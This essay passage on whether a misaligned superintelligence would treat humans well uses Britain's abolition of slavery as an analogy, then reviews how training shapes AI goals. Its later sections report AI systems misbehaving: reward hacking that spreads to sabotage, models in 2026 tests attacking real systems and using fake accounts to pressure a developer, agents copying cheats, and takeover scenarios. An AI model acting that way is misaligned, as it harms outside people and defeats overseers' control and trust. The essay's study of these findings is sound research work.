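The economist Scott Sumner goes further and argues that a misaligned AI would probably behave better than an aligned one. In *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey describes Sumner's example of an AI built by Nazis. An AI with its makers' values would share their hatred of Jews, whereas one that had escaped those values might come to sympathise with Jews. We probably hold some mistaken moral beliefs too, and a wiser AI might correct them. Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom moral truth depends on a society and its history, so his argument doesn't rely on ordinary moral realism. McCluskey finds the example partly right but thinks it works only if Nazi morality contained contradictions that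 the AI could discover.

Michael Huemer, another philosopher, uses moral progress as evidence for moral realism. Sceptics say our moral beliefs come from genes and culture, which don't tend to produce true ones. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Huemer replies that neither can explain why those beliefs have changed in the direction they have. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Governments gave up judicial torture, women gained the vote, and democracy spread to about half the world's countries. These changes all fit an outlook he calls liberalism, which treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion.

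Genes change too slowly to account for this. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and its population's genes barely changed in that decade. Culture can change quickly enough, but Huemer thinks it would be an odd accident for customs in nearly every country to drift in one direction on so many issues for centuries. He compares the pattern to science, in which early societies hold many different beliefs about the world and later ones converge as they investigate. In his view, slavery ended because it was unjust and people slowly came to see that.

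### How Britain ended slavery

Most of the historical debate is about Britain, which dominated the Atlantic slave trade and then spent decades trying to suppress it. In the 1780s about half a million enslaved people were growing sugar in the British West Indies. The Church of England owned one of the most prosperous plantations on Barbados, according to Mother Jones' *Against All Odds* (2004).

In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown traces organised opposition to slavery to the Quakers, a Christian group. Some Quakers objected to slavery as early as the 1680s, but others owned and traded slaves, and the group didn't begin to expel slaveholders until the 1760s and 1770s. The American Revolution then made the issue politically useful to Britons, who could condemn the rebels as slaveholders. Losing the colonies also led part of the British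 elite to wonder what else was wrong with the empire.

A small group in London began a national campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers its most important member, devoted himself to the campaign until Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1791, enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. Their revolution created Haiti, and no earlier slave revolt had won such a lasting victory.

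The act of 1807 stopped British ships from carrying captives but freed nobody who was already enslaved. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, even William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, wrote that year that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, after a major rebellion broke out in Jamaica at Christmas 1831 and the Reform Act of 1832 produced a Parliament less friendly to slaveholders. Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, and one petition carried the names of 187,000 women.

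Parliament passed the abolition act on 28 August 1833. It covered most British territories (Full Fact, *This is what we know about the government loan*, 2020), but forced "apprenticeship" kept many people in conditions close to slavery until 1838.

Emancipation was expensive. Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* studies the records of the £20 million that the government agreed to pay slave-owners. That comes to about £25 for each of the just over 800,000 enslaved people the act applied to, and none of it went to them. HM Treasury (2018) puts the total at about 40% of the government's spending in 1833. Brown explains that Parliament was willing to end slavery but wanted to protect the principle of private property, so it compensated the owners.

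Britain also tried to stop other countries' slave ships. It spent about £12 million on patrols, treaties, bribes and special courts between 1816 and 1865, according to a review essay in The New York Review of Books. The historian David Eltis, whose work the essay discusses, thinks the economic losses were much larger than this spending. With an open slave trade, British merchants would have sold more goods abroad, and consumers would probably have paid less for sugar, coffee and cotton. The immediate results were modest for such an effort. Traders still brought about 2.25 million enslaved Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and Eltis estimates that they would have brought about 290,000 more without British pressure.

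### Why Britain gave it up

For more than a century, British writers cited abolition as proof of national virtue. The historian Eric Williams disputed this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that profits from slavery had helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution, that the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and that British capitalists then dropped slavery because it no longer served their interests. If Williams was right, we can learn very little about moral improvement from abolition.

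But later evidence counts against the idea that slavery was already in decline. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher argued from trade figures that slavery's value to Britain was growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and that public pressure forced Britain to act against its economic interest. The West Indian share of British trade reached high peaks in the early nineteenth century and began its long fall well after the ban. Brown knows of no slaveholders anywhere in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

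Economic interest still played some part. UCL's *Legacies of British Slave-ownership* (2013) attributes the 1833 act to resistance by the enslaved, the popular campaign, and doubts in the financial and commercial sectors about slavery's long-term benefits.

There is good evidence that many Britons acted on principle. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the dominant factor in support for keeping them. This is stronger evidence than the petitions. Brown points out that signing a petition required no sacrifice from most people, because the effects would fall on strangers overseas, and that opposing slavery had become a way to show one's virtue. The patrols, by contrast, took ships, men and money even while Britain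 was at war.

Enslaved people had been fighting slavery all along by escaping, founding free settlements in the hinterland and revolting, although owners might punish resistance by cutting off an ear or an arm. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), MacAskill in his book credits the end of slavery to "formerly enslaved activists" and rebels as well as to thinkers and politicians.

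MacAskill also argues that abolition might never have happened, drawing heavily on Brown's research. Brown thinks the unlikely step was the rise of a mass movement, since no society had ever had one against slavery as such. Evangelicals found the cause useful for making piety fashionable, and Quakers found it useful for strengthening their own identity. The loss of America had also made Britons unusually willing to rethink their empire. Once a movement existed and renewed the fight in every generation, some kind of victory became far more likely.

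Brown admits that this cannot be tested directly. He argues that machines would not necessarily have made slavery pointless, because slaveholders have always used people for more than field work. Slaves have served as soldiers, household servants and government officials, and sexual exploitation has been among the most common purposes of slavery. A rich industrial country could still have used slaves for all of these purposes.

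Knowledge contributed to abolition, though less than Hall's argument requires. Pamphlets taught Britons what was happening on distant plantations, and many readers responded. But the idea that slavery was wrong was already old. A legal tradition going back to Rome held that slavery violated natural law, and its followers mostly accepted slavery anyway. Wyman-McCarthy adds that most Britons in the eighteenth century sensed that slavery was wrong and did nothing about it.

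Two cases that Brown describes are especially hard to reconcile with the view that people keep slaves out of ignorance. Quakers in Pennsylvania, where slavery was a minor part of the economy, became abolitionists. Quakers in Barbados belonged to the same religious movement, but the whole economy there depended on slavery, and the few dissenters were soon silenced and no abolitionist tradition developed. In the second case, some West African princes who traded in slaves were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas. They knew as well as almost anyone what slavery was like, but when they eventually got home, they went back to slave trading.

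Wiblin also asked Brown whether growing wealth and education would have ended slavery anyway. Brown called this wishful thinking, because the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as ancient Rome had been. If he had to defend a link between economic growth and abolition, he would point to the middle classes, who were rich enough to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented the power of those who did.

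### Why so many values changed together

Huemer could accept this account of Britain and still ask why slavery ended in every other country too, and why so many other values changed in the same direction. He notes that Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to help win the Civil War. If every abolition had its own local explanation like this, it would be a remarkable coincidence that slavery ended everywhere.

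These events are less of a coincidence than they seem, because they influenced one another. Brown argues that the movement for women's rights grew out of the campaign against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement later made gay rights more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Convergence and Compromise* that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. Abolition in so many countries is therefore much weaker evidence that slavery is wrong than it would be if each had reached that conclusion independently.

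Self-interest is another possible cause. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, discusses Nathan Cofnas's claim that self-interest and its long-term effects explain the spread of liberal values better than moral truth does. Most people benefit from a society that forbids others to enslave or torture them. Arvan thinks this explanation has a gap. For predictions about AI, whether moral truths exist matters less than why liberal values spread. If they spread because they benefited the people who adopted them, an AI that nobody could enslave or torture would lack that reason to adopt them.

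MacAskill and Moorhouse offer further explanations that give no assurance that progress will continue. Liberal values may have spread through a single historical trend that could have gone otherwise. If Germany had won the Second World War, for example, modern values might be more authoritarian. Or industrial economies may reward societies that treat people as equals, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. Countries may also have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* is right that anyone who draws conclusions about morality from growing agreement first needs a genuine history of how that agreement came about.

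Agreement can also be shallow. In 1890 the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Outward conformity turned into real belief without anyone needing a better argument. In other cases, people with very different values agree because they want the same things first, such as curing disease and ending poverty, but they might disagree sharply about what to do next.

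Moorhouse and MacAskill compare today's moral agreement to two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres. They will end up close together, but that is little evidence of where they would be after a hundred miles. If moral views drifted at random, the expected distance between any two would grow with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Moral reasoning presumably isn't random, but we can't learn much from today's agreement about how far from random it is.

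None of this refutes Huemer. Some people probably did reject slavery because they saw that it was unjust, and that may be part of why the movement lasted. But even if he is right, history shows only that humans can discover moral truths and sometimes act on them. Hume and Kant disagreed about whether such truths would motivate a different kind of mind.

### What abolition depended on

Slavery was a relationship between humans, and several features of that relationship helped end it. The table compares those features with the position of humans after an AI takeover.

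| What helped | In the British case | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Shared psychology | Accounts of cruelty moved readers who could imagine the pain | Depends on what the AI's training gave it |
| Victims could speak | Former slaves joined the campaign | Yes, but the AI would need a reason to care |
| Victims could revolt | Haiti in 1791, Jamaica in 1831 | Almost certainly not |
| Rival powers | Britain and America used slavery against each other, and Britain later pressed other states | Only if several AIs shared control and disagreed |
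| Voters with little at stake | Most petitioners owned no slaves | Not if a single AI made all the decisions |
| Affordable cost | £20 million, plus decades of patrols and lost trade | Perhaps, if humans needed only a small share of resources |

Of the forces that helped end slavery, revolt and rivalry would most clearly fail after an AI takeover, because takeover means lasting control. If a group of AIs took over, they might still compete, and one might champion humans to embarrass another, much as Britons condemned American slaveholders. That offers only slim hope, since the rivals could settle their differences without us.

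Britain abolished slavery when people who didn't own slaves outvoted people who did. A single AI would be more like a Barbados planter with no Parliament above him, because it would be deciding whether to end a practice that benefited it.

Shared psychology might matter more than anything else in the table. Campaigners' readers already knew that pain is bad and that parents love their children, so campaigners had to show them that Africans felt the same pain and loved their children too. New facts about whom it was hurting could similarly change what an AI did if it already cared about suffering, but if it cared only about paperclips, those facts would merely help it predict how people would react.

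### Whether a wider circle would include us

In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), McCluskey estimates a more than 90% chance that the future will belong to agents who cooperate, partly because they follow an ethical system at least as advanced as ours. He is much less sure that these agents will cooperate with humans. The AIs might benefit greatly from cooperating with each other while excluding us. The Atlantic slave trade relied on cooperation between European merchants and West African elites, who together exploited people weaker than either group.

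The evidence for continued cooperation is also better. We can measure its results in income and life expectancy, which mean much the same in any century. But we judge whether the moral circle has improved by our present standards, and any society that did this would find that history had been leading up to its own values. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a passage by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which people standing along a beach at sunset each see a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and each could conclude that they are standing in a special place.

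McCluskey cites the essayist Gwern Branwen, who doubts that the moral circle has steadily widened. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern observes that people once gave enormous moral weight to gods, ancestors and graves, most of which modern societies have dropped from the circle. We don't count this as narrowing because we think gods don't exist and the dead can't be harmed. That may well be right, but it means we count additions to the circle as moral progress and explain away the removals. The same explanation doesn't cover prisoners, another of Gwern's examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise name the huge rise in incarceration as a possible case of moral decline.

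Being included in a wider moral circle would not always be pleasant. McCluskey notes that parents now allow children much less freedom to wander than they did when he was young, treating them like zoo animals whose keepers put safety before happiness. He can easily imagine AIs treating humans that way.

Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, is the strongest evidence against the analogy. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, and that humans kill about 200 million chickens every day. Knowledge, including knowledge of animals, grew enormously over the same period. McCluskey argues that most people seem to know something is wrong with how farms treat chickens, but respond mainly to the price of better treatment. He thinks greater intelligence has done nothing to improve how humans treat chickens and cats,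 though greater wealth has helped a little.

The main difference between slavery and our treatment of chickens is that chickens can't campaign for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that oppressed groups won much of the moral progress of the past by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens depend entirely on humans who choose to speak for them. After a takeover, we could still speak for ourselves, unlike chickens, but we would have lost most of the power to strike or revolt, which gave other people a reason to listen to oppressed groups.

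A rough calculation shows how much this counterexample matters. Suppose one explanation of moral progress is that knowledge leads the powerful to protect the weak, and a rival explanation is that they do so mainly under pressure or when it is cheap. Give each a 50% chance at the start. Say that abolition was 90% likely if the knowledge explanation is true and 50% likely if the pressure explanation is true, since the movement might never have begun. Abolition alone then raises the knowledge explanation to 64%. Next, say that the growth of factory farming was 20% likely on the knowledge explanation and 80% likely on the pressure explanation. With both pieces of evidence, the probability of the knowledge explanation becomes

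(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.31.

The inputs are guesses, but anyone who considers abolition and leaves out factory farming has chosen half of the evidence.

McCluskey also has an explanation for why people protect some animals and not others. Caring for a dog shows your neighbours that you are cooperative, partly because dogs can display gratitude and partly because other people see you with them. Caring for an octopus does much less for your reputation. He sees no obvious reason why superintelligences would need to impress one another by being kind to humans.

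### A circle that widens past us

Humans might lose out even to an AI with wide and sincere moral concern, depending on how it ranked the beings it cared about. People usually justify putting themselves above animals by pointing to human abilities, such as our intelligence or the depth of our relationships. A superintelligence that learned this principle from us could design beings who surpass us in all of these abilities. It might then give them our land and energy for the same reasons we give when we clear a forest to build a hospital.

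Even if all beings above a certain level count equally, so that none outranks a human, humanity could still be outnumbered. An AI that could support a thousand new people with the resources that one of us uses might prefer the thousand. Our prior claim to the Earth would not count for much unless the AI gave special weight to people who already exist, or to their rights.

Hall sees a milder form of this danger. He writes that if machines became more honest and caring than we are, they might refuse to deal with us, and that we would deserve it. He hopes we would instead learn from them and improve.

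The abolition of slavery offers little guidance on whether a misaligned superintelligence would destroy most of the value of the future, because abolitionists never had to choose between freeing people and replacing them with better people. Whether such a replacement would be a loss depends on whose good matters morally.

### What defenders of the analogy can say

Defenders can answer that factory farming is recent and may turn out to be brief. Slavery lasted for thousands of years before anyone organised a movement to abolish it, while factory farming already has campaigners against it. A superintelligence might get through the equivalent of centuries of moral debate in an afternoon. It would also be extremely rich, so if wealth makes people kinder to animals by making kindness easier to afford, it might do the same for an AI's treatment of humans. This is a serious reply, but it shifts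 the argument from whether the AI would know what is right to whether it could afford to do it. The AI would still have to care about us at least slightly, and what it would gain by keeping us alive or trading with us is a separate question.

Hall's best reply is that AIs will be familiar with human morality, because people will construct them entirely from human ideas. An AI may have read nearly everything that humans have written, including the arguments of the abolitionists, whereas a chicken farmer has no comparable access to the perspective of chickens. If so, the shared psychology that mattered so much in the 1780s might partly carry over to AIs. But the AI will also have read the arguments of the slaveholders, and the princes who returned to slave trading show that understanding the victims is not enough. The reply succeeds only if training makes an AI care about what it has read.

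Sumner's position is more cautious than his example of the Nazi AI might suggest. McCluskey reads him as arguing mainly against people who are almost certain of doom, and thinks he succeeds, because uncertainty about moral circles is probably enough to keep a sensible estimate of the probability of doom below 90%. McCluskey says that lowering the estimate to 50% would require analyzing the goals that developers are likely to train into AIs. Abolition therefore seems to make it harder to be sure that a misaligned superintelligence would treat us badly, but to give only weak grounds for expecting it to treat us well.

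### The same history and the ownership of AIs

Some people use the history of slavery to make a different point about AI, with humans as the slaveholders. Hall imagines offering a contract to an AI that doesn't exist yet, under which he will build it if it agrees to work as a slave. The AI can then either be a slave or not exist. A human, by contrast, can be killed, enslaved or left free, and only leaving him free is moral.

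Hall thinks the contract might justify owning AIs in the short run. Many humans have chosen slavery over death, and engineers could make sure that an AI would agree to the terms. He expects this defence to weaken once people see that free and responsible AIs are possible. He also notes that if the comparison held exactly, deciding not to build an AI would be like killing someone for refusing to be a slave.

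MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a harder case, in which people design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy serving them. Their servitude might still be wrong, but they would never revolt or petition. Any movement to free them would have to begin, like the campaign for chickens, with the people who gain most from the status quo.

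## What goals training gives to AI systems

If greater intelligence rarely corrects an AI's goals, the goals it has when training ends matter a great deal. Hall's hope that AIs will take their morality from human writing also depends on what goals training produces.

The argument for a nearly worthless future depends on those goals being far from ours. An AI that cared about people but was vain, or too ready to cut corners, would be misaligned, but after a takeover it might still fill the galaxies with lives worth living. An AI that wanted something no human has ever wanted probably would not. How much value would be lost through an error of a given size is a separate question. Evidence that AI systems misbehave is therefore not enough to support the claim that their goals are far from ours, because either kind of goal could cause the misbehaviour.

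### How a model gets its dispositions

A modern AI model gets its goals from training, not from code that developers write line by line. Developers start with a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human-written text. Training adjusts the numbers slightly after each wrong guess. To predict the text of a novel or an argument well, the network has to learn what people want, fear and believe. By the end of this stage, called *pretraining*, it can continue a text in the voice of an honest or a dishonest character.

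Further training favours some of those voices over others. People compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Some companies also write down principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, and have a model grade answers against them. In *reinforcement learning* on practical tasks, the model attempts something a program can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a high mark.

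An AI system may score well in training for reasons its developers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both systems scored well in training, and nobody could have told from the scores that they had learned the wrong thing.

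### The case that the goals would be alien

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from natural selection, the one process known to have produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. A taste for sugar helped because sugar supplies energy, and a desire for sex helped because sex led to children. These drives served reproduction well for most of human history. Then people invented reliable contraception and sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Many people use both even though they know why the desires for sugar and sex evolved.

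One argument is that training gives an AI drives that lead to high scores in the situations training covers, but that those drives may lead it to pursue very strange things once it can invent new options. Sucralose, for example, gave people an option their ancestors never had, and their choice revealed an existing taste for sweetness. A superintelligence would invent more new options than any species has. Its preferences would also be hard to predict, just as someone who knew only that humans need energy could not have predicted ice cream.

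The book adds that an AI with many drives would never be satisfied, because "at least one is likely to be open-ended". If each drive independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one open-ended drive would be about 79% with thirty drives (1 − 0.95³⁰), but only 14% with three. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book shortly before taking a job at the AI company Anthropic, objects that it gives no strong argument for expecting many drives. An AI might care about only one thing, such as its own version of reward.

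He also objects that an open-ended drive would not necessarily lead an AI to seize power, because the drive could be weaker than the AI's reluctance to do so or its fear of failing. This is a good objection to predictions that an AI will take over, but a weaker one to predictions about what it would do afterwards. An AI with twenty modest drives and one open-ended one could satisfy the modest ones with a single planet's resources, and the open-ended one would then determine what happened to the other galaxies.

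Yudkowsky has also become more pessimistic since *Value is Fragile*. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book makes little use of the older argument because with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects an AI to acquire a few goals that look roughly right in training but that, when fulfilled to the extreme, lead to nothing like what anyone hoped for. This now worries him more than an AI that gets love and happiness right but leaves out music.

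### The case that the goals would be close to ours

The evolution analogy has a serious weakness. Natural selection could not have made early humans care directly about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. But during pretraining, a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, before developers try to make it honest or helpful. Carlsmith grants that a model could understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape the model's eventual goals.

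Unlike evolution, developers can write down what they want, search for situations where the model goes wrong, and retrain it. Anyone able to test Stone Age humans would quickly have discovered that they did not care about reproductive fitness for its own sake.

This training often carries over to new situations. Kundu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model trained on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity behaved well in a surprisingly wide range of cases. Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count only the failures. They took the alarming behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, but they did not treat the shortage of similar episodes as evidence that it is easier than they had thought.

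A stronger argument applies to systems trained only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training optimises these systems to imitate humans, and an AI that took total control and accepted human extinction would be a terrible imitation of one.

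A commenter on the EA Forum, where the paper's summary appeared, replied that nobody has taken over the world because nobody could. They argued that history is therefore evidence of human ability, and very little evidence of what people would do with unlimited power. Another commenter answered that most people given ten million dollars would not take great risks to reach ten trillion. The first said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted that much without broad consent, provided they could get it and keep it. The objection seems right about control, but it mostly doesn't weaken the point about extinction, since even most tyrants want people to rule.

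The bigger difficulty for the value of the future is that today's leading models are not pure imitators, because companies also use reinforcement learning to make them as competent as possible. Cohen and Hutter themselves regard competent long-term planners trained in this way as a plausible cause of extinction. Their argument shows that the first stage of training probably pulls a model towards human limits, but it can't show how much of this effect survives the later stages.

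### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AI systems would look strange if we understood them. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to assume that an AI's motives must be exactly right for the AI to be safe.

He asks us to imagine one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout the second AI's training. If caring about honesty keeps the first AI from lying to gain power, caring about schmonesty might well do the same for the second. The two concepts need to agree only in the dangerous cases that actually arise, much as two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy at work.

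Carlsmith draws a comparison with image recognition. A program can label photographs of cats reliably while using features no human would use. But if someone asked it to produce the most cat-like image possible, small differences between its concept and ours could matter enormously. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like labelling, because the AI only has to recognise certain actions and reject them, while designing the whole future is more like producing the most cat-like image.

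Such refusals can still fail. A prohibition may not cover every harmful plan, and an AI that pursues its goal hard enough may choose a plan that isn't covered. The AI will pursue its goal anyway if the prohibition carries too little weight, and may be too timid to be useful if it carries too much. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can still restrict. He calls it extremely scary to depend on strange and poorly understood motives in more powerful AIs.

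His review is therefore a weaker objection to the claim about value than it may appear. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a future optimised very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be roughly worthless by human standards. He hopes that AIs will not take over. If an AI takes over anyway, its refusals have already failed, and what it wants from the future matters.

He also uses "alien" more narrowly than the argument about value requires. He counts motives as human-like if they are built from human concepts, so an AI that wanted paperclips, in our ordinary sense of the word, would have human-like motives, but its universe would be no better for that. When judging experiments on current models, it helps to ask whether a model is pursuing something people recognisably pursue, including for bad reasons, or something that would mean nothing to us.

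### What experiments on training have found

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about ethics. When the researchers asked the trained model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised the enslavement of humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

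Anthropic obtained a similar result in November 2025 from a more natural starting point. Its researchers gave a pretrained model hints about *reward hacking* (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), then trained it on coding tasks the company really uses. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model began to misbehave in many other ways when it learned to cheat. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post on the same experiment, lists sabotaging safety research and framing colleagues as examples. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour went away.

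Both results suggest human-like faults. The same code had different effects depending on what writing it implied about the writer, and a system with no grasp of human ideas about character would have no reason to respond that way. In human stories, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program often behaves badly in other ways, whereas a teacher who writes the same program for a class does not. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) found that training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to cheat, without showing how to cheat, could increase or decrease cheating.

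This is only partly reassuring, because a villain from human fiction may want power, and a superintelligent one could kill everyone. But villains usually want subjects, admirers or revenge, and a universe arranged to serve those goals would still contain minds, though perhaps miserable ones.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for stable preferences by repeatedly asking models to choose between two outcomes and testing whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. It fitted larger models better than smaller ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. People ordinarily care about the outcomes being compared, but few would defend that exchange rate, so the result isn't clear evidence of either alien goals or a familiar human fault. It is also based on answers to forced choices, and a model that answers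 consistently might never act to bring about the outcome it prefers.

The nearest thing to an alien goal comes from a study of *reward-seeking* by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader will reward. Reward hacking requires no such beliefs. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that spins in circles and scores well, although the system steering it has no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without hacking, as when it writes honest code only because it expects a grader to reject anything else.

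Asking a model about its motives would not have been reliable, so the team changed its beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader preferred a certain style of programming and the developer preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The team then measured

grader gap = (share of programs in the style when the grader prefers it) − (share in the style when the developer prefers it).

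If a model used the style in 80% of programs when the grader preferred it and in 30% when the developer preferred it, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero.

The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. In invented documents that set users, developers and regulators against each other and involved no grader, the average gap stayed small. In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or success, much more than the early version's did. As a check, the team measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average gap on one style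 was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This result gives some support to the idea of alien goals, because no human cares about the output of an automatic grader for its own sake. If a superintelligence wanted only a high score, it might use the reachable universe to produce and protect that score, and the result could be as empty of value as a universe of paperclips. But students who write whatever the examiner likes behave in a similar way, and they may want the grade as a means to a career. The measurement can't distinguish a model that wants reward as a final goal from one that seeks it for some other purpose. These versions also hadn't yet had safety training.

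### When Claude models attacked real systems

In 2026, several models from Anthropic's Claude series did real damage by accident during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases, covering seven test runs lasting 10 to 34 hours. In each, the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

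In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Yet when investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had reached that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

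The investigators also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not stop it. One unambiguous statement that a server was live stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

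Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers the difference small, but it suggests that the model's reports depended partly on its audience.

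These incidents point to human-like faults. People who have put hours into a plan often explain away signs that they should abandon it. Two other models also behaved much as people do. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack, while an unreleased research model stopped when it realised its mistake. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it carried on in most replays. The resemblance to people may be superficial. A system trained to continue text could persist with a plan simply because the text so far is full of it.

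More training seems to help. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also thinks it should have included exercises in Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. A version trained with a larger set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. In another simulation, eight of the company's models never attacked an outside organisation, but one that researchers had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

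In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving harmful code. The finding of no concealment therefore applies only to the four earlier cases. Still, deceiving someone to get a job done is a recognisably human fault, and it is not evidence that the model had strange goals.

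### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also depend on what other models do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents were given programming problems with one faulty test. Honest code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

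Agents copied cheats less often when the cheats were rejected, but rejection did not prevent copying. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem, so the earlier cheating had no permanent effect on them. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

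Vaid compares this to human conformity, since people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. If so, the result is another human-like fault. The paper also offers a simpler explanation, that the others learned a working method from the teammate's code. That would be evidence of neither human-like faults nor alien goals. Under either explanation, a group of AIs might behave much worse than tests of its individual members suggest, which matters because a takeover could involve a group.

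### From present models to a superintelligence

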